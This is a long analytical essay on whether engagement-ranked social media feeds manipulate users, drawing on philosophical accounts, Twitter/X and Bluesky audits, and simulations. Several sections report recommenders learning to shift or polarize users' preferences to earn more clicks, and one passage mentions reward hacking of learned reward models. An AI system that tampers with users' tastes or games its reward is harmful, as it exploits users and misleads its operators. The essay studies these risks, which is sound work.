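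| A stranger's face makes Daniel want to drink | Not manipulation, because nothing aims at this effect | Not manipulation, because the effect doesn't explain the face |

The second view is closer to how people usually talk, since hardly anyone would complain about the tap video. It also requires much more evidence.

### Can anyone explain what a neural network picks?

Graff thinks Pepp and her coauthors are moving in the right direction, but objects that their condition often can't be applied. Modern feeds rely on deep neural networks, and it is often impossible to explain why a network produced a particular output. If the charge of manipulation depends on such an explanation, Telos, the company behind Sharely, might escape it simply because nobody understands its algorithm. Graff considers this unacceptable, which is one more reason he prefers to speak of risks to autonomy.

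The natural reply is that we can explain the outputs in general without explaining any of them in detail, because we know the objective. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), another of Klenk's posts, makes this argument about YouTube. We can say metaphorically that its recommender wants people to spend more time on the site, and the system's objective supports the metaphor. Similarly, if a choir admits only people who can sing a high C, that rule explains why all its members can, but not how any of them learned to.

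This reply succeeds if the question is why X put a post first. The post had the highest score after adjustments, which is a good explanation even if nobody understands the network. But often nobody knows why the network predicted that the user would probably reply, and Graff's objection applies there. This hardly matters for Klenk, since choosing by predicted reactions already shows indifference. It matters a great deal for Pepp and her coauthors, because a 6 percent chance of a comment may reflect an insult or an interesting question, and the user's judgment is likely to have been bypassed only in the first case.

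The general explanation also has exceptions. When X lifts a post because it comes from a little-known account, that rule explains the post's position better than any predicted reaction does. Graff mentions that advertisers' choices and human moderators shape feeds too. If a model wrongly predicts that a post will provoke people, the post has no such tendency, so the tendency can't explain why anyone saw it. Where a network picks the whole feed directly, as at Sharely, training for clicks explains why the patterns in its choices raise clicks overall, but some of those patterns may be by-products that do nothing for clicks.

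None of this clears Telos, because one can test an explanation without looking inside the network, by changing the objective and seeing how the feed changes. In the invented example, the provocation stays on top without the points for comments, and also if the platform counts comments but not viewing time (0.63 to 0.20). Someone who removed one term at a time might therefore conclude that neither mattered. Only when both are gone does the friend's news come first, by 0.10 to 0.03. That would establish that the provocation led because of the comments and attention it was likely to attract. The platform would have to learn from the user whether it attracted them by getting around her judgment.

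## Do clicks and watch time show what users have reason to see?

Defenders of engagement ranking can reply that clicks already show the platform what users have reason to see, because people usually have some reason for what they open. The man with the dripping tap watches the washer video because it may help him, and people read a friend's news because they care about the friend. If clicks mostly follow reasons, a model that predicts clicks well will track many of those reasons, even though nobody designed it to.

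This would not satisfy Klenk, who asks how the system came to choose a post. But if clicks closely matched what users have reason to see, users would lose little even on Klenk's view, and Pepp and her coauthors would have little to object to.

The defense treats clicks as revealed preferences, which are wants inferred from a person's behavior. Stated preferences are what people say they want when asked. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that economists have tended to trust behavior more, because people's answers may not predict what they do and may reflect what they think the questioner hopes to hear.

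### A bowl of chips

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give an example of what can go wrong. A party guest has nearly emptied the bowl of potato chips in front of her. Her host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when she is hoping that someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would be fine.

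They turn this into a model of a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only their behavior. They leave out the profit motive on purpose, to see how much goes wrong without it. In the model, each user has an impulsive side, which reacts to the item in front of her, and a reflective side, which thinks ahead. The model uses four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to her reflective side, as long as that side still wants more.
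- W is what she gives up by consuming an item, since she could be doing something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that her reflective side still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to her impulsive side, in which case she takes the next one automatically.

Kleinberg and his coauthors call p "moreishness", after the British word for food that makes people want more. A visit then has two phases. In the first, the user wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each. In the second, she has had enough but carries on for as long as her impulsive side keeps reaching for the next item. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. Adding the two phases gives

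items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the value would be negative, her reflective side decides not to come at all.

Suppose a chip is worth 2 to the guest while she still wants chips, each one costs her 1 because she could be talking to someone instead, and q is 0.8. The host tries out more and more moreish recipes:

| Moreishness (p) | Chips eaten, on average | Value to the guest |
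|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 (she stays at home) |

A host who counts chips sees each new recipe as an improvement until the guest stops coming. In this example, the guest eats the most chips at the point where the party is worth nothing to her. Kleinberg and his coauthors compare her to users who spend hours on a platform and then suddenly delete their accounts.

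The host could instead have served something the guest enjoys for longer. With p at 0 and q at 0.875, she would also eat eight and the host would see the same empty bowl, but the visit would be worth 8 to her instead of 2.

Raising p alone always makes the visit worth less, but moreish things are often more enjoyable too. Suppose the value of a chip rises with moreishness, from 2 when p is 0 to 2.4 when p is 0.5, and so on. The value of the visit then rises from 5 to 6 as the guest goes from five chips to six, but falls after that and reaches zero between 13 and 14 chips. A platform like this would help its users by increasing engagement up to a point and harm them by going further, while its engagement figures would rise throughout.

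Defenders can still appeal to return visits. In the model, the reflective side decides whether to come, so return visits are better evidence of what people want than the length of a visit. At a workshop cited by Milli and her coauthors, 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention, so survey answers and retention do seem to be related. But a return visit shows only that the user expects to gain something. The guest comes back to the party with moderately moreish chips (p = 0.75) just as reliably as to the one with plain chips, though she gets less than half as much out of it. The model also assumes that users know what a visit will be worth on average. People who underestimate how long they will be stuck may keep coming back even when the visits leave them worse off.

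Kleinberg and his coauthors treat the preferences of a person's reflective side as her real ones. This is a reasonable simplification, but those preferences can differ from what she has reason to want. Someone who has resolved to watch only lectures may have a good reason to laugh at a friend's video for a minute. What people want on reflection is better evidence of their reasons than what they click, but it can still mislead.

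### What Twitter's users thought of their feeds

The model shows that engagement and value can differ. In February 2023, Milli and her coauthors tested how much they differ in practice on Twitter (now X). They recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension, which hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then saw all these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, such as how angry its author was, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

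The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets ordinarily vary. By a common convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Engagement ranking compared with newest first | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or their side | +0.24 |
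| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most for the defense. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the ones the engagement ranking chose. But the difference is tiny for a system that could use each user's history and was competing with a list sorted by time. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. If time spent closely tracked what people had reason to see, we would expect them to clearly prefer the tweets the ranking chose. Among political tweets, they preferred the ones the ranking had not selected for engagement.

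When the researchers sorted the same tweets by participants' ratings, the result was less angry. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. The ratings were not especially high-minded, which makes it less likely that participants were trying to impress the researchers by hiding that they enjoy angry politics. The result also shows that the ratings are an imperfect guide to people's reasons, because a voter can have good reason to read an opponent's argument that she would rather not see.

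The audit captured one moment, and X has since replaced the ranking model. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. People often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so it had already partly influenced the list of newest tweets, which may have made the differences look too small.

### Likes, replies and later evidence

More recent work suggests that the answer depends on the kind of engagement. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), they collected the feeds in September and October 2024, asked the users about 19 personal values, such as tolerance and tradition, and then checked which of these values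 the posts expressed.

The team reports in *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* (Fast Company Middle East) that the accounts people followed mostly matched their values, as did much of what they engaged with. Yet the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with their values than posts that agreed with them. The researchers trace this to replies. People often replied to posts they objected to, and the ranking seemed to give replies far more weight than likes, although replies made up only 6.8 percent of interactions. The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans.

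This partly helps the defense, because it suggests that likes and follows do carry information about what people value. But X has long weighted replies heavily, and in August 2026 a reply still counted ten times as much as a like. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told critics of the study that X had known that people who replied angrily to posts were being shown more posts like them. He wrote that in July X had given the reply prediction "a 15x boost" for posts by friends, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. (The code that X published in August raises this weight from 5 to 20, so he may have meant an increase of 15 points.) Bier gave no data, but the change would make sense if replies to strangers were poor evidence of interest.

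Users may have reason to see a post that conflicts with their values. A nurse may reply to a false claim about a vaccine because she thinks somebody should correct it, and she may be glad she saw the post. But her reply gives the platform little reason to think she wants twenty more like it the next day.

In another study, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people could sort their feeds by the values they wanted to see. The resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement order, so among posts the platform had already picked, engagement ranking reflected those values no better than a random shuffle would have.

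William Brady's group ran a longer test on the social network Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Americans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest first, and one reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. The engagement feed contained about 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election and nearly 80 percent more after it. After the election, people with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

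The engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. That makes the experiment a weaker test of the defense, because a company's ranking model presumably does raise engagement, and users might also like its choices better.

For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 young Americans who wanted reliable news but often engaged with unreliable sources. The participants put together a feed for an imaginary person and considered it better and more satisfying than one that maximized engagement. The researchers left out people without this gap between what they wanted and what they engaged with, so the study can't be used to estimate how common it is.

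People may also know things about their own tastes that their past behavior doesn't reveal. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) examined MovieLens, a site that recommends films based on its members' ratings. A member's own guess about how she would rate a film predicted her later rating better than all of the recommender's signals combined. Adding her guess to those signals cut the forecast error by a quarter, while adding the signals to her guess improved the forecast little. Films are unlike posts in a feed, since people choose them one at a time and can usually say in advance what they expect. Asking also burdens members, and most ignored the question. Still, if asking adds this much on a site that already collects ratings, a platform that relies on clicks probably misses a good deal too.

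### When the feed changes what people want

All of this assumes that users' preferences already exist and the system only has to find them, but feeds can also change people. In a 2023 experiment on X, switching people from a chronological to an algorithmic feed raised their engagement and shifted their political opinions (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). If a feed can influence what people will click on later, it can increase clicks by finding out what they want or by changing it.

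A two-step example shows how the second route can produce more clicks. Suppose a platform can show a user either a recipe or a rumor about a celebrity, and will then show her one more item of the same kind. She clicks on the recipe with probability 0.5, and seeing it doesn't change her tastes, so she clicks on a second recipe with the same probability. The platform can expect 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 clicks. She clicks on the rumor with a probability of only 0.4, but seeing it makes her so curious that she clicks on the next one with probability 0.9. The platform can then expect 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 clicks.

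A one-step predictor, which considers only the next click, picks the recipe because 0.5 is more than 0.4. A long-horizon learner, which tries to maximize total clicks, picks the rumor. Developers usually build long-horizon learners with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns which sequences bring the most reward. The program can learn to pick the rumor from data showing that people who saw rumors early on clicked more later, without any concept of curiosity or taste.

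The result doesn't depend much on the details. If the rumor makes the user curious only when she clicks on it, and the platform otherwise shows her a recipe next, the rumor still scores higher, 1.06 to 1.0. If the platform gives later clicks less weight, the rumor scores higher as long as a later click counts for more than a quarter of an immediate one.

A long-horizon learner can also benefit users. The first lesson of a chess course might have the same numbers as the rumor, because few people want to start but those who do soon want more. A one-step predictor would never recommend the lesson. But the long-horizon learner cannot distinguish a taste worth having from a worry the user would be better off without, since both appear as a probability of 0.9.

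One-step prediction doesn't prevent such changes either. If a friend sends the user the first rumor, the one-step predictor will predict that she will probably click on the second, and it will keep supplying rumors. It exploits her curiosity even though it wasn't trained to make her curious. Milli and her coauthors also note that platforms compare ranking algorithms in A/B tests to find the ones that keep users coming back. If a company keeps whichever one-step model retains the most people after a month, the company itself is selecting over a long horizon.

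*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a temporary campaign that a platform ran for a social good. The recommender learned from behavior the campaign had caused and changed users' feeds accordingly. People remained more engaged after the campaign ended, which nobody had planned.

### Simulated users

Nobody can directly observe how a real person's preferences change, so researchers have studied simulated users whose preferences they know exactly. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) represented a user's tastes as an angle on a circle. All the users started near 130 degrees. At each step, the recommender offered several items, and a user was more likely to choose items closer to her tastes. Her tastes then drifted toward whatever would be convenient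 to like, given what she expected the recommender to offer. The researchers also made users more predictable near certain angles, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there.

Carroll and his coauthors trained a one-step recommender and a long-horizon one, and measured the value of what people chose by three sets of tastes: those they had at the time, which corresponds to ordinary engagement, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommender had shown them items at random. They call the changes in taste under random recommendations natural preference shifts.

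| Recommender | Value by tastes at the time | Value by starting tastes | Value by "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender achieved the most engagement by gathering users in one part of the circle. What they ended up choosing was worth nothing by their original tastes. The one-step recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. When the researchers trained the long-horizon recommender on all three measures together, users stayed much closer to where they had started. Engagement fell about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28, which a company would certainly notice, though Carroll and his coauthors describe the loss as slight.

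In practice, a company wouldn't know its users' true tastes, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices and repeated the exercise with simulated users based on that model. The penalty still worked, although some estimates were far off.

The penalty measures how far people's tastes have moved, not whether they had good reason to change. Someone who takes up chess also ends up far from her starting tastes. Carroll and his coauthors acknowledge this and don't want a system that keeps people as they are. They propose the measure only as a cautious way to flag changes that deserve a closer look. Using random items as the baseline for natural change is also debatable, since nobody's tastes develop by watching random videos.

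Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a more precise version of the question that Pepp and her coauthors ask, whether the effect on people explains the influence. A system is capable of user tampering if influencing people's opinions or interests would help it earn more reward later. It exploits user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences.

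Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea on five simulated users, with a program that recommended 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for example, clicked on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. They assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a probability of 0.75, because some studies of social media have found an effect of this kind. They did not give the program this rule, only data on which posts the users clicked on.

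The program learned a strategy in three stages. During roughly the first quarter of the posts, it identified which side a user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, although the user seldom clicked on them. For the rest, it showed posts from the user's own side, which the user now clicked on much more often. This strategy can produce more clicks overall. Suppose, with an invented number, that eight opposing posts are enough to bring the strong left user to the maximum. The expected total would be 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks, compared with 12 if the program showed her left-wing posts throughout and her tastes stayed the same. The program didn't use this strategy on the centrist, whose preferences it couldn't change, but it did use it on partisans who weren't in its training.

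A much simpler program got about as many clicks. It chose the first ten posts at random, then stuck with whichever source had done best. Its random phase may also have polarized some users by accident. The learner therefore gained little by tampering, but it repeatedly adopted this strategy when the researchers retrained it. A company that looked only at total clicks would have had no reason to prefer either program.

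The simulations show that a program can learn to do this from clicks alone, without anyone intending it, but neither shows that real feeds do it. Carroll and his coauthors say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change people, and Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule under which polarizing users increases the recommender's reward. Whether a deployed system would do the same depends on how easily feeds can change real people and on how far into the future its reward extends.

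### How far ahead do deployed systems look?

X's formula is mostly one-step, since it scores each post by the reactions it is likely to get. It accounts for the future indirectly by giving points for following the author, because a new follower is likely to see more of that author's posts.

*GenRec* (2026), which describes a ranking model that Netflix built on a large language model, notes the risk that such a model might promote binge-watching over discovery. Netflix's engineers therefore estimate from past data how strongly each kind of short-term engagement correlates with long-term outcomes, and they give the more promising kinds greater weight in training. They chose this over full reinforcement learning because it is simpler, more stable and cheaper. Pinterest has tried something similar with people's visits to images they had saved earlier. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes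 a two-month test in 2025, with about 12 million users in each group, in which clicks on saved images during later visits rose by 0.95 to 1.42 percent. Returning to something one has saved is probably a better sign of considered interest than a first click.

Recommender systems use reinforcement learning on a large scale, above all at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the company deployed a recommender trained partly with reinforcement learning in its two main feeds, which have 400 million daily users. In tests, the recommender alone matched the older multi-stage system. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on its successor, warns that when the reward comes only from models that estimate users' reactions, a recommender may learn to raise the models' estimates without pleasing users, a problem known as reward hacking. The new version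 raised the time people spent in Kuaishou's main app by 0.467 percent and in the lighter version of the app by 0.741 percent.

A recommender that uses reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily optimize for the long term. If its reward covers only reactions to the videos it is offering now, training doesn't reward changing what people will want tomorrow. The system in *RecoMind* (2025) optimizes over a single session. In a video platform's test on 40 million users, people watched 8.85 percent more videos than with a one-step recommender. "Long watches", defined as those lasting at least ten seconds, rose by 15.81 percent. The paper treats such gains as evidence of user satisfaction, but the chips example is a reason to doubt that inference.

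Another Kuaishou system has the longest horizon, as it tries to maximize the value of the whole relationship between a viewer and a creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports tests of it on 20 percent of users. In the short-video feed, watch time rose by 0.131 percent and weekly retention by 0.021 percent, which the company considers highly significant at its size. In the livestreaming feed, where viewers can give hosts paid gifts, total revenue rose by 38.64 percent. That increase could include spending by viewers who found hosts they are glad to support and by viewers who grew more attached to a host than they would want to be on reflection, and the revenue figure doesn't separate the two.

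## Does every feed manipulate, including chronological and edited ones?

A platform that stops ranking by engagement still has to put its posts in some order, and the posts that come first have an advantage. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of academic papers on Bluesky, found strong effects of position on likes and reposts. The top posts may also have been fresher or better, so position may not explain the whole difference. Still, every order influences readers, and if influence were enough for manipulation, every feed would manipulate.

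Klenk's definition requires more. A feed's order manipulates readers if it serves to produce some effect on them, such as a click or a longer visit, and isn't explained by the aim of revealing reasons to them. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk says a method reveals reasons if it makes a person more likely to do what her reasons support because she recognizes those reasons. Arguments, pictures and displays of emotion can all do this.

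Suppose a town's main bridge will close on Monday for four weeks, and on the same day two local celebrities quarrel in public. A woman who drives across the bridge every morning has a good reason to learn about the closure. Whether she hears about it depends on how her feed, newspaper or search engine orders the day's news.

### Newest first

In a chronological feed, the council's notice is at the top when it is posted at seven in the morning, but by evening it is below forty posts about football. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) predicts this for any newest-first feed, because new messages quickly displace older ones regardless of quality or relevance.

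A chronological feed puts football on top because those posts are the most recent. Nobody chose that order to show the driver her reasons or to hold her attention, so whatever effect it has on her is accidental in Klenk's sense. Alphabetical order doesn't depend on people's reasons either, and a phone directory doesn't manipulate anyone into calling the names listed first.

The verdict is less obvious if one asks why the platform uses the rule. Companies adopt and drop chronological feeds for commercial reasons. A company may drop its chronological feed because people spend more time with a ranked one, bring it back to placate users who are threatening to leave, or offer it only because the law requires a feed without profiling. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) simulated a switch to newest-first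 on Italian Twitter. Engagement fell modestly in the simulation, and it also fell when experimenters switched real users of Facebook and Instagram. The paper treats such losses as a reason against adopting a change.

It seems better to separate the choice of a rule from the choice of posts. The company may use the rule to keep the driver as a customer, but it doesn't pick the football posts for that purpose. If the motive behind the rule determined whether a feed was manipulative, a chronological feed run to keep customers would be manipulative, while an identical one run by volunteers wouldn't.

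Chronological order favors accounts that post a lot. In Pisani and his coauthors' model, an account's visibility in such a feed is proportional to how much it posts, so an outlet with 40 posts a day gets four times the visibility of one with 10. They fitted the model to monthly data on retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. Under Twitter's ranking, visibility also rose with posting, but less than proportionally. If it rose with the square root, for instance, the busier outlet would be only twice as visible. The researchers could only estimate visibility, because they had to infer what people saw from what they retweeted. Although chronological order favors frequent posters, switching to it in the simulation spread people's attention over more accounts and made the audiences of different accounts overlap more in every month studied.

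Posting often puts an account's posts at the top of a chronological feed without giving anyone a reason to read them. An outlet that posts every half hour to stay on top is trying to affect readers and may well be manipulating them, but the newest-first rule it exploits has no such aim. Frequent posting also matters when interpreting audits that use newest-first as a baseline. Milli and colleagues measured how much Twitter amplified an account by subtracting the number of its tweets in people's chronological timelines from the number in their engagement timelines. Elon Musk's account was amplified far more than any other. The method compares the two orders fairly, but an account with zero amplification may still be prominent because it posts all day.

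### Search results and star ratings

Someone who types the name of the bridge into a search engine has said what she wants to know. If the search engine puts the council's notice first because it answers her query, the ranking serves to show her something she has reason to know. Stray and colleagues add that search results tend to be much less personalized than recommendations, so they depend more on the query. Advertisements on the same page should be judged separately because, as Graff notes, platforms tend to use different algorithms for search and ad targeting.

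Search engines often learn which pages are relevant partly from what earlier searchers clicked. Whether this is selection by effect depends on what the clicks are for. An engineer can use them as evidence that a page answers the question, or can try to get as many of them as possible. The difference shows when the results page already gives the date of the closure and the driver leaves without clicking. An engineer who uses clicks as evidence would count this as a success, but one who wants as many as possible would get more by hiding the date.

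Recommendations based on star ratings date from the 1990s, when the first collaborative filtering systems matched people with others of similar taste. A film site might predict that a member will give a film 4.5 stars because members with similar taste did. Like an engagement-ranked feed, the site selects by predicted response, and the arithmetic can be the same. But her stars record what she thinks of a film after seeing it, whereas she clicks before she knows what she will get. If the site shows her the prediction, it tells her that people who share her taste thought highly of the film. Klenk accepts this kind of testimony as a way of giving reasons, as when a friend says that all the experts think smoking causes cancer.

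A site can lose this defense by choosing, among films with similar predicted ratings, those that earn it the most, or by replacing star ratings with viewing time. Sites are often tempted to do the second. *Recommended Selves* quotes Seaver's observation that recommenders take behavioral signals "as more truthful than users' explicit ratings".

### Editors and click tests

Editors want readers too, and Klenk's view allows this. In one of Klenk's examples, a marketer puts up a poster that lists the actual benefits of a new medicine. He needn't care about every passerby's goals, and he may want to sell the medicine purely for his own benefit. But to avoid manipulating people, he has to want their decision to buy it to come from seeing their own reasons for doing so.

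By this standard, an editor who leads with the bridge because thousands of her readers drive across it isn't manipulating them, even if she hopes the story will sell papers. She would be manipulating them if she led with the quarrel, and a large photograph of someone crying, because that sells. Klenk says that competition for attention encourages people to pick the cruder, more controversial image, and that this may be manipulative even if they mean no harm. Edited front pages therefore can't all be judged alike, and a single page may contain both kinds of choice.

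Many news sites let readers' clicks choose the headline. They run an A/B test and keep the version that draws the most clicks. Suppose an editor tests three headlines for the bridge story, with these invented results:

| Headline | Clicks per 1,000 visitors |
|---|---|
| Mill Bridge closes Monday for four weeks | 40 |
| Mill Bridge closes Monday: three ways around it | 60 |
| Drivers are furious about what happens on Monday | 90 |

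The third headline wins because it withholds the news. The first loses partly because a driver who reads it already knows to take another road and doesn't need to click. Klenk's point about websites that automatically install the winning design applies to the third headline. But if the newspaper requires every headline to say what happened, the third never enters the test and the second wins. Clicks still decide the winner, but only among headlines that give the driver the fact she needs.

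An engagement-ranked feed in effect applies the click test to everything it could show, separately for each reader and usually without such a rule. It puts the quarrel first if its model predicts that the quarrel will get more comments and longer viewing, and the driver's need to get to work on Monday affects the ranking only to the extent that it makes her react.

Outsiders can check whether a feed's order depends on something other than what its posts tell people. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compared posts with identical text in Bluesky's custom feeds. In 33 percent of the matched sets, a feed returned one copy and left out another. In 6.8 percent, one copy reached the top ten while another didn't appear at all. The same text can give readers different reasons depending on who posts it, since a notice about a bridge is more credible from the council than from a stranger. But the gaps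 were closely related to each author's history on the feed. Even when the copies went up within half an hour of each other, authors new to a feed were 27 percentage points less likely to appear. A long history may be a rough sign of reliability, but it is also just a record of having appeared in the feed before.

### Does the charge cover too much?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether every influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion counts as manipulation. A view that counts nearly all such influence as manipulation has a problem with ranking. If search engines, film sites, newspapers and feeds all manipulate people, the charge does not distinguish engagement ranking from other ranking, and it gives a platform no guidance, since the platform has to choose some order. Stray and his coauthors ask what social media should optimize for, if not engagement,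 and doubt that one can build a system that avoids bad results without also defining good ones.

Klenk's view condemns many more feeds when applied to the operator's choice of ranking rule than when applied to the reason each item got its place. Stray and his coauthors point out that every recommender has to be useful to its operator by some measure, even at publishers that don't expect to make money from it. If an operator's interest in the rule were enough to make a feed manipulative, nearly every feed would be, including newest-first ones. Looking at why each item got its place also fits Klenk's own cases better. The marketer doesn't manipulate, although he profits from the poster, because he chose it for what it tells people. The politician who uses sound arguments only to win votes does manipulate, since she picks each argument for its effect.

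Klenk's reply to the objection is that manipulation isn't always wrong. Cardiff University makes a related point about influence in general, using Sunstein's example of a passenger who warns the driver about an obstacle. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that manipulation is wrong insofar as it violates norms that call for persuasion in a given context. Hardly anyone expects reasons from an app full of funny dog videos, so ranking them by predicted laughter seems harmless, but people do expect a news page to lead with what matters. This reply is hard to apply to a general-purpose feed, which ranks dog videos, quarrels and news on one scale.

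Another reply is that indifference comes in degrees, even if manipulation, on Klenk's view, doesn't. Suppose three editors know that leading with the quarrel would sell 500 copies and leading with the bridge 400. The first would give up as many as 150 sales to lead with the more important story, the second 50 and the third none. Only the first leads with the bridge. The second and third both lead with the quarrel, but if the gap were 30 copies, the second would choose the bridge and the third still wouldn't. The number of sales an editor would give up is a reasonable measure of how much she cares about showing readers the reasons they have.

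The same idea works for software. A platform could add a term to its scoring formula:

score = predicted engagement + w × (how well the post shows this reader her reasons)

Nobody has a generally accepted way to measure the quantity in brackets, but a useful measure would have to show how much the term changes the feed. If its weight w is zero, the feed is wholly indifferent to showing people reasons. If w is positive but tiny, the feed may behave almost as though w were zero. One could run the ranking with and without the term and count how many posts change. If only one in 35 does, the term hardly constrains the choice, whatever the company writes about it. The count would also be low if the most engaging posts already showed people their reasons, in which case readers would lose little. This is compatible with Klenk's binary view, on which showing reasons either played a decisive role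 for each post or didn't. A feed can still be more or less manipulative overall because it contains many posts.

Dowding and his coauthors, whose examples come from politics and public policy, also measure manipulation by degrees, with what they call a "hypothetical disclosure test". The name suggests an exercise for feeds, imagining that readers are told why each item is where it is. Few people would be bothered by "We put the bridge first because many of you drive across it", but many would be bothered by "We put this first because people like you tend to lose their temper at it". Asking only whether the influence would survive the disclosure isn't enough, because Zaire, in Klenk's example, knows exactly why she sees advertisements for baby products, and they work on her anyway. A better question is whether she would accept the explanation as a good reason to see them.

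### One page for everyone or a page for each reader

Neither part of Klenk's definition mentions personalization or scale. Reddit's r/popular page collects popular posts from across the site and doesn't depend on each user's history the way X's feed does. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) tracked how posts moved on the page and found a pattern consistent with engagement-based ranking, in which recent activity was especially influential. Comments that the researchers classed as undesired did little to move a post up, but they slightly reduced the chance that it would move down. If the page orders posts this way to get reactions, the definition applies to it as it does to a personalized feed. A personalized order needn't manipulate, though. Even a chronological feed is personalized, since it depends on whom the user follows.

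Personalization can strengthen a feed's effect whether its ordering serves people's reasons or ignores them. A front page that is the same for everyone has to show the bridge story to people who never drive, while a system with data on who crosses the bridge could show it only to those who need it. But Klenk warns that software can infer a good deal about people's beliefs and desires and use it to steer them. Each person can then be shown the provocation that works on them. A personalized page is also harder to criticize because only one person has seen it, whereas anyone can complain about a newspaper's front page.

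Scale matters more for how bad the manipulation is. On Graff's alternative account, online influence is wrongful, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it. Suppose one person in 10,000 is vulnerable to a certain kind of post. A newspaper with 5,000 readers probably has no such reader, but a platform with 100 million users has about 10,000 of them. Its engineers can predict the harm without knowing whom it will affect, and although they must put posts in some order, they could refrain from using this one.

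Scale can also spread the habit of manipulating. In another post, Cardiff University's *The Dark Side of Digital Influence*, Klenk worries that well-meaning people will drift into manipulation without noticing when software increasingly determines which influence succeeds. An editor who studies what gets clicks may start writing headlines like the one about furious drivers even without a test.

The following verdicts apply Klenk's definition to the choice of particular items and leave aside why a company adopted the rule.

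| Kind of order | Does it aim at an effect on the reader? | Does it pick items to show reasons? | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | No | No | Not manipulative | The time of posting sets each post's place, so its effect on the reader doesn't |
| Search results ranked by relevance | Yes, to answer a question | Yes, if clicks are only evidence of relevance | Usually not manipulative | Whether an answer without a click counts as a success |
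| Recommendations from star ratings | Yes, to help someone choose | Yes, by passing on the judgments of people with similar taste | Usually not manipulative | Whether the predicted rating sets the order, or viewing time and profit do |
| Front page chosen by editors | Yes, they want readers | Sometimes | Depends on the editor and the story | Whether editors would give up some sales to lead with what readers need to know |
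| Front page with click-tested headlines | Yes, to get clicks | Only if a rule limits which headlines enter the test | Manipulative without such a rule | Whether every candidate has to tell readers what happened |
| Engagement-ranked feed | Yes, to get reactions and viewing time | No | Manipulative | Whether anything besides predicted reactions constrains the order for the sake of readers' reasons |

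## Is the manipulation in the ranking, or in features such as autoplay and infinite scroll?

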